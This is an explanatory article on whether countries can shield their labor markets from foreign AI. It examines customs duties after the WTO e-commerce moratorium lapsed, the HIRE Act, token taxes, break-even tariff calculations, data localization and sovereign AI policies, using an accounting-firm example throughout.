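# Can a country shield its labor market from foreign AI through trade barriers?

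## What it means to import AI labor

Governments have long protected workers from foreign competition with tariffs and quotas on the goods that foreign workers make, and with immigration laws that limit how many foreign workers may enter. Artificial intelligence (AI) bypasses both. A program running in a data center in one country can keep books, answer customers or write software for a buyer in another, without any people or goods crossing the border. Some economists now count such programs as a kind of worker. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls them "synthetic labor," meaning software that does a wide range of human cognitive tasks, and that a firm can copy almost instantly and run in many places at the same time.

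Foreign AI labor is the work that AI does for domestic customers when a foreign firm owns or runs the AI. If it resembles imported labor, a country might tax, license or ban it like any other import, hoping to keep the work for its own people. Whether that could succeed depends a good deal on how the AI labor enters the country.

### Five routes across the border

Suppose an accounting firm with twenty employees keeps the books and files the tax returns of local shops, clinics and builders. A junior bookkeeper left last year, and the firm did not replace her because an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, opening files and using other software) now does most of her work. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) begins with a similar firm, which now serves more clients per paid hour. Its customers are all still domestic, but part of what they pay now goes to a supplier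 abroad.

**A hosted model.** In the simplest case, a firm rents an AI model that runs on its developer's computers. For example, a firm whose bookkeeper used to match bank statements against invoices now sends both to the developer's data center and gets the matched ledger back in minutes. The developer charges by use, usually per token, which is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Text crosses the border in both directions, and the firm's payment crosses it too. Trade lawyers call this cross-border supply, or Mode 1, in which a service is sold from one country into another without anyone moving. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, also treats AI as an imported input that firms buy again each period and never own.

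Customs officers see none of this. The tax authority can see payments to a foreign company in the firm's books, and many countries already require businesses to declare tax on services they buy from abroad, though the buyer supplies the figure. Imports are even harder to see when firms buy through an intermediary. Bookkeeping is much the same from one firm to the next, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that such occupations leave room for intermediaries that develop an agent once and supply it to many firms. The accounting firm might then pay a local company, which pays the model's maker abroad.

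**AI inside ordinary software.** The firm's existing accounting package adds an AI assistant. Statements and ledgers travel as before, but the firm now pays for the AI through a subscription it has held for years, perhaps with the vendor's local subsidiary. A tax official reading the invoice finds a line for software and cannot tell how much of it is AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) documents how smoothly this kind of sale goes. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where companies store and review their code, offered its coding assistant Copilot to existing customers, whose contracts already came up for review regularly. By mid-2025, 62% of the 5,414 multinationals in the sample had adopted it. Copilot ran first on an OpenAI model and later on others as well, so the AI underneath a product can change while the customer keeps paying the same vendor.

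A clinic may drop its accounting firm and send its receipts to a company abroad that runs AI agents with a few human reviewers. The company returns finished accounts, and the clinic pays it directly. The tax authority can see an import of accounting services, and where accounting is a licensed profession, the licensing body can ask who signed the accounts. Neither can tell from the accounts whether a person or a program prepared them. Differences in regulation give firms a further incentive to arrange work this way. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* points out that firms can route the AI-intensive part of their operations to whichever country has the weakest rules on AI at work.

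**A downloaded model.** Some developers publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's involvement. The accounting firm can download one and do its reconciliations on its own computer, offline if it likes. The file crosses the border once. Often the maker charges nothing, and the firm pays only for the computer and the electricity. The only official who sees any part of this is the customs officer who cleared the computer's processor, and the same chip could have been bought for playing video games. This case is at the edge of the definition because the foreign maker no longer runs the model and may earn nothing from it, but the firm still leaves the junior post unfilled.

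**Goods made abroad with AI.** One of the accounting firm's clients makes furniture. A foreign competitor starts using AI agents for design, purchasing and bookkeeping, cuts its prices and exports chairs to the client's country. The importer pays the manufacturer and declares the chairs' value and country of origin to customs, but the declaration doesn't show how much of the price went on AI. If the local furniture maker closes, the accounting firm loses a client because of AI, even though the AI did none of the firm's own work. Tariff officials already deal with imports like these, but they can tax only the furniture.

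AI used abroad can also reduce a country's income without being imported, and import barriers can't prevent that loss. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) gives the example of Mexicans working abroad, who send less money home if AI reduces demand for labor in the countries where they work.

### Ownership, location, and AI as such

A government that dislikes these developments may object to a foreign company owning the AI, to the AI running on foreign soil, or to a machine doing the work. These objections are easy to confuse, and the accounting firm example helps distinguish them.

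The firm would not hire a bookkeeper under a law that bars foreign-owned models or one that requires all processing to happen inside the country. If the law bars foreign-owned models, the firm switches to a domestic one. The fees then stay in the country, which is a real gain and answers Levy Yeyati's worry about firms that produce more per paid hour while generating less income at home. If the law instead requires local processing, the foreign supplier rents space in a local data center, a few technicians find work there, and the country's courts can reach the servers.

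Only a rule against using AI for bookkeeping, regardless of who owns the AI or where it runs, would directly protect a bookkeeper's job. Such a rule would have to apply to domestic AI too, so it would hardly be trade policy. If it covered most of the economy, it would amount to opting out of advanced AI.

Rules on ownership and location can still protect jobs by accident. If the domestic model is poor, or costs more than a junior employee's salary, the firm may go back to hiring. This protection lasts only while domestic AI lags behind, and governments that want nationally owned AI are usually also paying to improve it.

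### What AI agents can do, and what has happened to jobs

How much this matters depends on how well the agents do the work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026) reports that some researchers predict advanced systems will become "drop-in remote workers", which an employer could assign to a job as it would a person working from home. Current systems can't yet do this, but they are getting close on parts of the work. On GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks that took professionals about seven hours each, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time.

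The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It consists of projects like those freelancers sell online, often several days' work each, and an agent completes a project only if its result is at least as good as the human one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, completed 15.8% of them. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out less than eight months earlier, so the figure at the end of 2026 is probably higher again.

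The gap between 83% and 15.8% has a lot to do with how well defined and self-contained the tasks are. Even the benchmark projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. In the accounting firm, matching payments to invoices is a well-defined task, but working out why a builder's cash takings fall every August is less so and may require calling the builder.

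The evidence of job losses is concentrated among young workers. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by CLS Blue Sky Blog. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to look beyond software. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations with the most tasks that AI can do and grew by about 10% in the rest, a relative gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The paper finds no such gap among experienced workers and no displacement across the economy as a whole.

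Raymond and Dillon come closest to proving that AI caused the fall in employment among the young. GitHub's customers had fixed the dates of their contract reviews before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review was apparently unrelated to its hiring plans. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. Comparing the two groups, Raymond and Dillon estimate that firms that adopted Copilot because of the review cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to about 39, and hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers. These firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical headcount did not change within the year. Hiring did not move to India, their main offshore hub, and if anything it slowed more there than at headquarters.

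Even so, the same paper attributes at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to a slump in those occupations that was unrelated to Copilot adoption. Its data also stop in June 2025, before most of the agents described above existed. And someone a large company turns away may find work at a smaller one.

Other evidence is more mixed. Tucker, a US Census Bureau economist, found in *You're (not) Hired* (2026) that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI, with hiring dropping immediately after ChatGPT appeared. The speed of that drop is a reason to doubt that AI caused it, because the models of 2022 could do very little. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), lists other possible causes: rising interest rates, over-hiring during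 the pandemic, and remote work, which makes juniors harder to train. It also reports that advertised jobs for software developers have lately grown faster than those for other occupations. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might finally be widespread enough to cause one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap they found shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

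The sources disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that it has since late 2022, especially for the young. SIEPR finds that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. The two may differ partly because they rank occupations by exposure differently. The Richmond Fed (2026) falls in between. It finds that AI exposure is an important but not dominant reason why unemployed people are taking longer to find jobs, and that less-exposed workers account for about half of the slowdown.

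The evidence suggests that AI has cut the hiring of juniors in work that consists mostly of writing code, and probably in some similar office jobs, but that its effect on total employment is still too small to detect. The damage comes through jobs that employers never advertise, so a trade barrier would mostly help people who are not yet in those jobs, and they would find it hard to know that it had helped them. The American evidence is also largely about American AI. Copilot belongs to Microsoft and first ran on an OpenAI model, so it is an import for a German company but not for an American one. A barrier against foreign AI would therefore have done nothing for the junior engineers whom American firms did not hire.

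The case for trade barriers also depends on forecasts of how AI will affect jobs. Tawil divides opinion into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade, the patient expect the change to take several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. If the excited are right, trade barriers would keep out a technology that would have helped workers.

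### The argument for a shield

A shield is a barrier that keeps demand for domestic human workers higher than it would be without it. The definition turns on the result. A tariff that the accounting firm pays every month while its junior post stays empty raises revenue and shields nobody. The case for a shield needs four premises:

1. The barrier reaches the AI, so that some official can find the foreign AI work and tax it or stop it.
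2. Firms cannot cheaply bypass it, for example by replacing a hosted model with a downloaded one.
3. It raises demand for human work at home, which in the case of a tariff means a rate at or above the break-even tariff, where foreign AI costs the buyer as much as a person.
4. The country can bear the cost in income and military strength.

The argument fails if any one of these fails completely, but each can also hold in part. A barrier that blocks hosted models but not downloaded ones would still bring back some junior jobs, at firms that would rather hire a bookkeeper than maintain a machine to run the model.

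## Tariffs and taxes on foreign AI

A government that wants the accounting firm to hire someone for its empty junior post might start by making the AI agent more expensive. People use the phrase "tariff on AI" loosely for at least four charges, which are paid by different parties and handled by different offices.

| Charge | What it taxes | Who pays | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duty on electronic transmissions | The value of something delivered from abroad over a network | The importer | Customs |
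| Digital services tax | The local revenue of large online firms | The online firm | The tax authority |
| Tax on payments to foreign suppliers (the US HIRE Act bill) | Business payments to foreigners for labor or services | The domestic business that makes the payment | The tax authority |
| Token tax | The tokens that a model processes and bills for | The AI company | The government, using figures from the cloud company that runs the model |

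The customs duty and the tax on foreign payments are designed to target foreign suppliers. A digital services tax falls mostly on foreign companies because most very large online firms are foreign. A token tax falls equally on domestic and imported models.

### The moratorium on customs duties

For 28 years, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Ministers first made this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, in Geneva in May 1998. Members gave up almost no revenue at the time, because companies sold few products over networks. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) recounts that ministers had to renew the moratorium about every two years. It lapsed in 1999 and again in 2003, when conferences in Seattle and Cancún broke down over other matters. The promise was in a declaration outside the treaties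 that WTO dispute panels apply, so no member could bring a case solely because another had broken it.

The ministers also never defined an electronic transmission. Suppose a foreign AI company sends a finished ledger to the accounting firm. Some developing countries, including Indonesia, held that the promise covered only the signal carrying the ledger, so governments could still tax the ledger itself, which holds nearly all the value. Many trade scholars took the promise to cover products that used to travel on paper or disk, such as films, games and software. On that reading, a downloaded open-weight model is probably exempt as software, but the ledger is a service and isn't covered. A mixed group including Australia, Canada, Japan and the European Union (EU) read the promise as covering both the signal and its contents, because a ban on taxing only the signal would mean very little. The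 EU has also long maintained that many transmissions are services, which aren't subject to customs duties.

The argument, in which neither side said much about office workers, mattered more as trade moved online. Developing countries rely on customs revenue more than rich ones do, and some lost part of it as books and films began to be delivered digitally. Some also wanted duties to protect their young digital firms. Opponents cited economic models in which the duties raise little money and do more harm than an ordinary consumption tax that treats foreign and domestic sellers alike.

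In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal of the moratorium, and members agreed to it only with an expiry date. In 2024 they extended it until the next ministerial conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first. At that conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States gave up its demand for a permanent moratorium and asked for one lasting to the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the usual two years. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to the 2030 date. Because the WTO decides by consensus, the two objections blocked the extension, and the moratorium expired at the end of March.

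Smaller groups then renewed the promise among themselves. The International Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported that 23 members pledged on April 2 not to charge each other duties, but only until the next meeting of the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between conferences. A second pledge, with no end date, took effect on May 8. Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* counted 19 members at the launch, and by September Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, listed 25, including the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The second pledge explicitly covers the content of a transmission, which settles the old dispute over scope for those who signed.

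A separate and more formal treaty, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, has 67 participants but not the United States. It permanently bans its parties from charging each other customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content. Its backers hope to bring it into force by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026), but they have not won the consensus needed to add it to the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States objected in October to the WTO's Director-General acting as the treaty's official keeper, and that the EU defended her.

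Türkiye has since dropped its objection to a longer moratorium, which leaves Brazil as the only holdout, according to Kanth. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the Council's October meeting ended without a decision. So no WTO-wide promise now stops a government from putting a customs duty on foreign AI, although that government's commitments on trade in services may. But many of the rich countries that buy American AI have repeated the promise to the United States. Under the May pact, the EU could put a duty on a Chinese model but not on an American one. India and Brazil have not joined the pact and have more room to impose duties.

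### What customs would have to find out

No WTO member charged such a duty during the moratorium, and Jose suspects that practical difficulty did more to prevent it than the moratorium itself. Customs law developed around goods that arrive at a known place on a known day. An officer has to determine what each shipment is, when it entered, what it is worth and where it comes from, all of which are hard to establish for the accounting firm's AI agent.

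The moment of import is unclear because reconciling a firm's accounts once with foreign AI may involve dozens of exchanges with a server abroad, including requests to the firm for a missing statement. Customs could instead apply the tariff to the monthly bill, but it would then be taxing a payment, which a tax office can do better.

The value of the AI's work is even harder to determine. If the firm pays a flat subscription, there is no separate price for the work on any one ledger. If the AI is built into the accounting package, customs would have to ask the vendor how much of the fee is for AI, and the vendor has an incentive to understate that share. An open-weight model may be free, in which case a percentage tariff on its price would collect nothing.

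Origin matters when some countries get duty-free treatment and others do not, as would now be the case. Suppose a Californian company trains a model that runs in an Irish data center, and a Brazilian intermediary adapts it for bookkeeping and sells it under its own name. A customs officer could justify assigning the product to the United States, Ireland or Brazil. The vendor may also change the underlying model midyear, as GitHub did with Copilot. Members of the African Continental Free Trade Area have started on this problem. Their digital protocol exempts digital products that originate in member states from duties, which obliges them to write rules of origin for those products.

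A country that taxes foreign AI must also classify what it is taxing. A ledger produced by foreign AI could count as software, data processing or accounting, and WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services. The classification determines which treaty applies and what rate is allowed.

Indonesia has gone further than any other country toward a tariff on digital goods. In 2018 it added a heading to its tariff schedule, number 99.01, for software and other digital goods delivered over a network. It set the rate at zero but required importers to declare the goods. It considered this consistent with the moratorium, which it read as covering only the transmission, not the content. A government can evidently list digital goods in its tariff schedule and require declarations. But Indonesia's case is little help in judging whether a real duty would work, because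 importers have no reason to dispute a value or lie about an origin when the rate is zero. Indonesia has since agreed, in a trade arrangement with the United States, to delete the tariff lines and suspend the declarations.

### Taxes that don't need a border

The other three charges avoid the question of when a ledger crosses the frontier, because each attaches to something a company already records.

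A digital services tax applies to the revenue a large online firm earns from customers in the country. The firm calculates and reports that revenue itself, so the buyer files nothing. Whether the tax covers AI bought by an accounting firm, for example, depends on which kinds of revenue the law lists and whether the AI company is large enough. Governments turned to these taxes because large digital firms earn a lot in countries where they pay little tax on profits, and international talks on how to divide the right to tax those profits have stalled. The United States has threatened tariffs in response.

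The U.S. Congress' *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), known as the HIRE Act, would charge American businesses a 25% tax on any fee, royalty or other payment to a foreign person for labor or services that benefit consumers in the United States. If a service benefits customers in several countries, the tax would apply only to the American share. The Treasury could require company officers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what each payment was for. The money would go into a fund for retraining, apprenticeships and grants to states.

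The business would also lose the right to deduct the payment from its taxable profit. $100 of domestic wages costs a profitable company $79 after tax, because the deduction saves it $21 at the 21% federal rate. The same $100 paid abroad would cost it $125. The $46 difference, $21 of which comes from the lost deduction, is what Janice Mays of the accounting firm PwC meant by "a 46% tax rate," quoted by Leddy in *Outsourcing Bill Catches Tax Community's Attention*. Relative to the $79 domestic cost, the bill works like a 58% tariff on foreign services (125 / 79 = 1.58). Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) called it "functionally a service-sector tariff."

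The bill doesn't mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover a foreign company's AI agents. An American accounting firm would owe the tax if it sent its bookkeeping to a person in Manila, but not if it sent the work to an American AI company. The bill would therefore push work away from foreign workers and partly toward American AI. If another country copied the law, its tax would apply to payments to American AI companies.

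Even so, a vendor may be able to avoid the tax by invoicing through a local subsidiary, since the buyer would no longer be paying a foreigner. The HIRE Act leaves it to the Treasury to write rules against such arrangements. *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, lists two open questions: avoidance through intermediaries and resellers, and how anyone would prove that a service benefited American consumers. Alan Cole of the Tax Foundation, also quoted by Leddy, thinks it is "often impossible" to trace foreign work to the customers it serves.

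The bill's sponsor, Senator Bernie Moreno, tried to pass it without a vote in September 2025. Senator Jacky Rosen objected, saying that she shared its aim but that complex legislation should go through committee. Moreno formally introduced the bill on October 6, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee, on which neither senator sits. In late August 2026, the bill tracker PolicyRisk showed no cosponsors and no votes. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

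A token tax exists only as a proposal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a percentage added to what an AI company charges a customer and paid to the government of the customer's country. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers to a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where the customer is.

The difficulty is that only the AI company knows how many tokens it really used. It can split the same text into tokens in several ways, swap in a cheaper model than the one it reports, or leave out the tokens a model uses in reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues therefore put the cloud company that runs the model between the AI company and the tax office, with an audit in three stages:

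1. The cloud company compares the reported token counts with its own usage logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for an average run of that type of model, an idea borrowed from taxes on oil companies in countries such as Norway. Rates would differ by language, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.
3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show an outside auditor how the model produced its output.

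Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are still unsolved research problems. For now, a token tax would have to rely on the third, which AI companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. Some AI companies also own the clouds they run on. Irwin and colleagues would hold the combined company to the same duties, so it would in effect audit itself. The scheme would not cover a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computer.

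The proposal deliberately leaves a larger gap in its protection for workers. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business buys from another, to avoid discouraging investment. A shopkeeper who pays for a chatbot to help with his personal tax return would pay the token tax, but an accounting firm that uses an agent in place of a bookkeeper would not. Standard tax theory supports the exemption. However, the paper presents the token tax as a descendant of the "robot tax," which is meant to stop the tax system from favoring machines over employees, and employers choose between the two when they buy AI for their business. A government that wanted to protect jobs would have to drop the exemption.

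Tax offices have a major advantage over customs in taxing foreign AI because they already know how to collect returns, check invoices and punish false ones. Faivre and Cen (2026) emphasize this advantage in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, but they also warn that "AI-ness" is hard to define. Once every accounting package includes AI, a tax on AI will either apply to software in general or encourage companies to call their AI something else.

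### The break-even tariff

Even if a government solves these problems and can tax every foreign AI service the accounting firm buys, the rate has to be high enough to change the firm's decision. In an opinion piece on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, one contributor raises, but does not recommend, the idea of taxing any AI service until it costs as much as a person.

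Say a bookkeeper's time on one client's monthly reconciliation costs the firm $40 and the AI does the same job for $1. Call the human cost H, the AI cost A and the tax rate t. The firm uses the AI as long as

(1 + t) × A < H

and it is indifferent when the two sides are equal, which gives the break-even tariff:

t = H / A − 1

With the numbers above, the break-even tariff is 40 / 1 − 1 = 39, or 3,900%. If the cost of the AI then falls to 50 cents, the break-even tariff rises to 40 / 0.5 − 1 = 79, or 7,900%. With the tariff still at 3,900%, the taxed price of the AI would drop to $20, and the work would go back to the AI.

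Levy Yeyati's model contains the same condition. As long as the AI costs less than the person after tax, it does every task it can, so a tax below the break-even rate brings back none of the work. The HIRE bill's tax, equivalent to 58%, would raise the price of the reconciliation from $1 to $1.58.

A fixed charge would work better than a percentage as AI gets cheaper. Closing the gap takes $39 per reconciliation when the AI costs $1 and $39.50 when it costs 50 cents. But no tax office can count reconciliations, and the nearest thing it might count is tokens. A fixed charge per token would collect the same amount per job if token prices fell, but only half as much if a new model did the job with half as many tokens. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing raw computation because the revenue stays steady when AI companies make their models cheaper to run. That is true only of a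 fixed charge per token, because the percentage markup they describe shrinks along with the price.

Tasks that AI does badly are a partial exception. Suppose a messier job also costs $40 by hand, the agent gets it right one time in five, and checking each attempt takes $5 of somebody's time. The firm then spends $1 on the AI, $5 on checking and an average of $32 on redoing the failures, or $38 in all. A 200% tax on the AI raises the total to $40, which is enough to make the firm give up on the agent. This saves little employment, because a person was still doing most of the work. If the agent improves until it succeeds nine times in ten, the total before tax falls to $10 and the break-even tariff rises to 3,000%.

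### How the seller absorbs a tax

So far we have assumed that the AI is sold at cost, as it would be if many sellers competed for the firm's business. A seller with few rivals can charge much more. Its price depends on how it and the buyer divide the saving, and a tax changes that bargain.

Levy Yeyati's pricing rule splits the saving according to the seller's bargaining share, written ζ (zeta). With c for the seller's own cost of doing the task, the price that the seller receives is

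P = ζ × H / (1 + t) + (1 − ζ) × c

The term H / (1 + t) is the most the seller could charge before the buyer went back to a person, and c is the least the seller could accept. At a share of one half, the price is midway between them. Without a tax, these limits are $40 and $1, so the AI company gets $20.50 for a reconciliation.

Now the government adds a 100% tax. The buyer still won't pay more than $40 in total, and half of that would go to the treasury, so the seller could receive at most $20. The price midway between $20 and $1 is $10.50. The buyer pays that plus an equal amount of tax, for a total of $21, which is 50 cents more than without the tax.

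| Tax rate | Seller receives | Treasury receives | Buyer pays | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.50 | $0 | $20.50 | AI |
| 25% | $16.50 | $4.13 | $20.63 | AI |
| 100% | $10.50 | $10.50 | $21.00 | AI |
| 1,000% | $2.32 | $23.18 | $25.50 | AI |
| 3,900% | $1.00 | $39.00 | $40.00 | Either |

A moderate tax can therefore raise a lot of money from a foreign seller while protecting almost no jobs. At a 100% tariff, the treasury collects $10.50, of which the AI company bears $10 and the buyer $0.50. The break-even tariff is still 3,900%, because it depends on what the AI costs to run, not on the seller's current price.

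A government could easily make the mistake of calculating its tariff from the market price alone. At $20.50, the break-even tariff would be 95% (40 / 20.50 = 1.95), so officials might impose 100% and expect firms to start hiring. They would be right if the AI company refused to cut its price, since the firm would then pay $41. The company might well refuse, because although Levy Yeyati's rule describes a bargain over each piece of work, AI companies commonly publish one price list for everybody, and a discount in one small country could lead customers elsewhere to ask for the same. A small country's tax might therefore bring back some junior posts for a while. But a rival with the same $1 cost could win all of that business by charging $10.50, and still make a large profit.

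If sellers compete until the price is close to $1, the tax falls on the buyers. Under a 100% tax, the domestic accounting firm pays $2, of which $1 goes to the treasury, and the bookkeeper's post stays empty. Whether a tax on AI takes money from foreigners or from local firms depends on the seller's bargaining share. Levy Yeyati does not observe this share and instead tries a range of values. The share can also shrink quickly once a good open-weight model is available.

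Where the seller has market power, the revenue is a gain for the country, and a government could spend it on retraining, as the HIRE bill would. The $10.50 is about a quarter of the $40 the firm would otherwise have spent on a bookkeeper's time.

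## Data localization, licensing and bans

Buyers can pay a tax on foreign AI and keep using it. Governments can also restrict foreign AI directly by requiring it to run inside the country, buying only domestic systems for their own offices, licensing AI services, banning specific products, or reserving certain tasks for people. Under most of these rules, the accounting firm still leaves its junior post empty because it switches to another AI supplier.

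### Data localization

Data localization rules require companies to store or process data inside the country. They affect hosted AI because the accounting firm cannot have a ledger reconciled abroad without sending bank statements there, which show who paid whom and what each builder's employees earn.

Countries differ widely in how much they restrict sending personal data abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, rank national laws on personal data from 0 (no rules) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). Canada is at level 1, and its firms may send personal data abroad freely but are liable if somebody misuses it there. Russia is at level 5. Firms there may send personal data to countries on an approved list and need permission for the rest. They must also store and process certain data about Russian citizens inside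 Russia (Aaronson 2025, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*).

Canadian rules let the accounting firm keep using its foreign AI, but the firm has to review the contract more carefully. Under rules like Russia's, the supplier has to run its model in a local data center, and the firm gets its ledgers as before. Suppose local computing costs twice as much, so that a reconciliation costs $2 instead of $1. The localization rule then works like a 100% tariff that raises no revenue, and the AI is still $38 cheaper than the bookkeeper.

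Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked data center openings in 158 countries. By 2024, 71 of these countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In most countries the new law made no difference to openings, but they rose by about a third in economies whose industries sell mainly to consumers, where personal data matters most. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining centers, which personal-data law doesn't cover, did not rise similarly, so a general push to attract data centers probably doesn't explain the increase.

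In their model, a country can also gain data centers while its firms compute less. Suppose a country's firms run 100 units of computing, 20 of them at home, and a new rule requires half to be at home. Home computing costs more, so the firms cut back to 90 units, 45 of them at home. Local computing has more than doubled, but the total has fallen by a tenth. Supporters of a shield could claim at most that tenth as protection for workers, and it would consist of tasks that were barely worth giving to a computer, unlike matching invoices.

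Economists have also estimated what localization costs. In the OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a joint study with the WTO by an organization of mostly rich countries, they model what would happen if every country adopted the same rule:

- If companies had to keep data at home but could still send it abroad, global GDP would fall by less than 0.1%.
- If countries also forbade transfers in finance, telecommunications and computer services, it would fall by 0.5%, and exports by nearly 1%.
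- If countries forbade all transfers of data, GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%.

Only the last of these would affect the accounting firm. Under the first it can still send its statements abroad, and the second doesn't cover accountants. The 4.5% loss comes from cutting off every use of foreign data, and hosted AI is only one of those uses. Even with that cutoff, the firm could use a model that runs locally. The figures are also for a scenario in which all countries localize at once, so they are a poor guide to what one country would lose by acting alone.

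Localization could bring back some bookkeeping work if foreign suppliers refused to run their models in the country. An AI company may not want copies of its best models in a place where police could seize them, and a small market may not justify a separate installation. A local firm would then choose among domestic models, open-weight models and a new junior employee, and it would hire only where the models did the job badly. But the largest companies are the best placed to comply. Aaronson reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can spread the cost of compliance more easily than smaller cloud companies can, so in most of the world a localization rule may strengthen the foreign suppliers that its backers hoped to hold back.

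### Buying domestic and "sovereign AI"

Many governments want an AI industry of their own, an ambition usually called sovereign AI. Aaronson prefers "AI nationalism" because the policies aim at national advantage. She finds these policies mostly in places that already have strong AI companies, such as the United States, China and the EU. Officials who pursue them hope, among other things, to limit the damage AI does to jobs, though the tools they use are an odd choice for that purpose.

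China's Document 79, a 2022 directive, requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Private companies have begun to follow. A state-owned power company that keeps its accounts in an American package with an AI assistant would have to switch to a Chinese package, very likely with a Chinese assistant. The switch would create jobs for programmers and salespeople at the Chinese vendor, but it wouldn't restore the work that the American assistant had taken over from the power company's clerks.

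Other programs go further and subsidize the AI itself. The EU's "AI factories" give start-ups and researchers supercomputers to build and test large models, and they admit only European organizations. Seventeen Chinese city governments have promised AI start-ups vouchers for time in state-run data centers. Each program makes domestic AI cheaper to build or run, which widens AI's cost advantage over a bookkeeper and does little to help workers who lost their jobs to foreign models.

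Aaronson asks whether these are "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in 1937 for governments' attempts to protect jobs during the Great Depression with tariffs and cheap currencies, at other countries' expense. The comparison fails on jobs, because a country that kept out foreign cloth in the 1930s needed its own weavers to replace it, while a country that keeps out foreign AI needs its own AI and hardly any extra bookkeepers.

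Preferences could still protect jobs if they made domestic AI expensive. Aaronson warns that AI nationalism can encourage monopolies, and a company with a captive market might charge far more than the $1 that a reconciliation costs it. Under Levy Yeyati's pricing rule, though, even a monopolist would charge $39.99, just under the cost of a bookkeeper, and keep the work. A company that charged every customer the same price would lose those whose bookkeepers cost less, and a few junior jobs would return there. This would be an odd way to protect workers, since most customers would pay a software company nearly as much as a bookkeeper costs.

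### Licensing AI services

China has the most developed licensing system for AI. Companies that offer the public generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) must register it with the internet regulator if it could shape public opinion or mobilize people. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the company files its algorithm with the national office and the generative service with the provincial one. The maker of an app that only calls an already filed model registers the app separately with the local office and, once it is running, must display the model's name and filing number.

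That last requirement gives officials something a customs officer never had with the accounting package, a public statement of whose AI is inside. A government that wanted to tax or limit foreign AI would find it valuable. China uses it for other ends, and the registry has grown at great speed:

| Date | Generative AI services on file |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
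| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first two counts come from Cui (2025), the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the last from the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which adds 955 registered apps built on filed models. Chinese companies put more services on file in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. A count of services doesn't measure how much work they do, but a country that was rationing AI labor would be unlikely to add nearly 500 new services in ten months.

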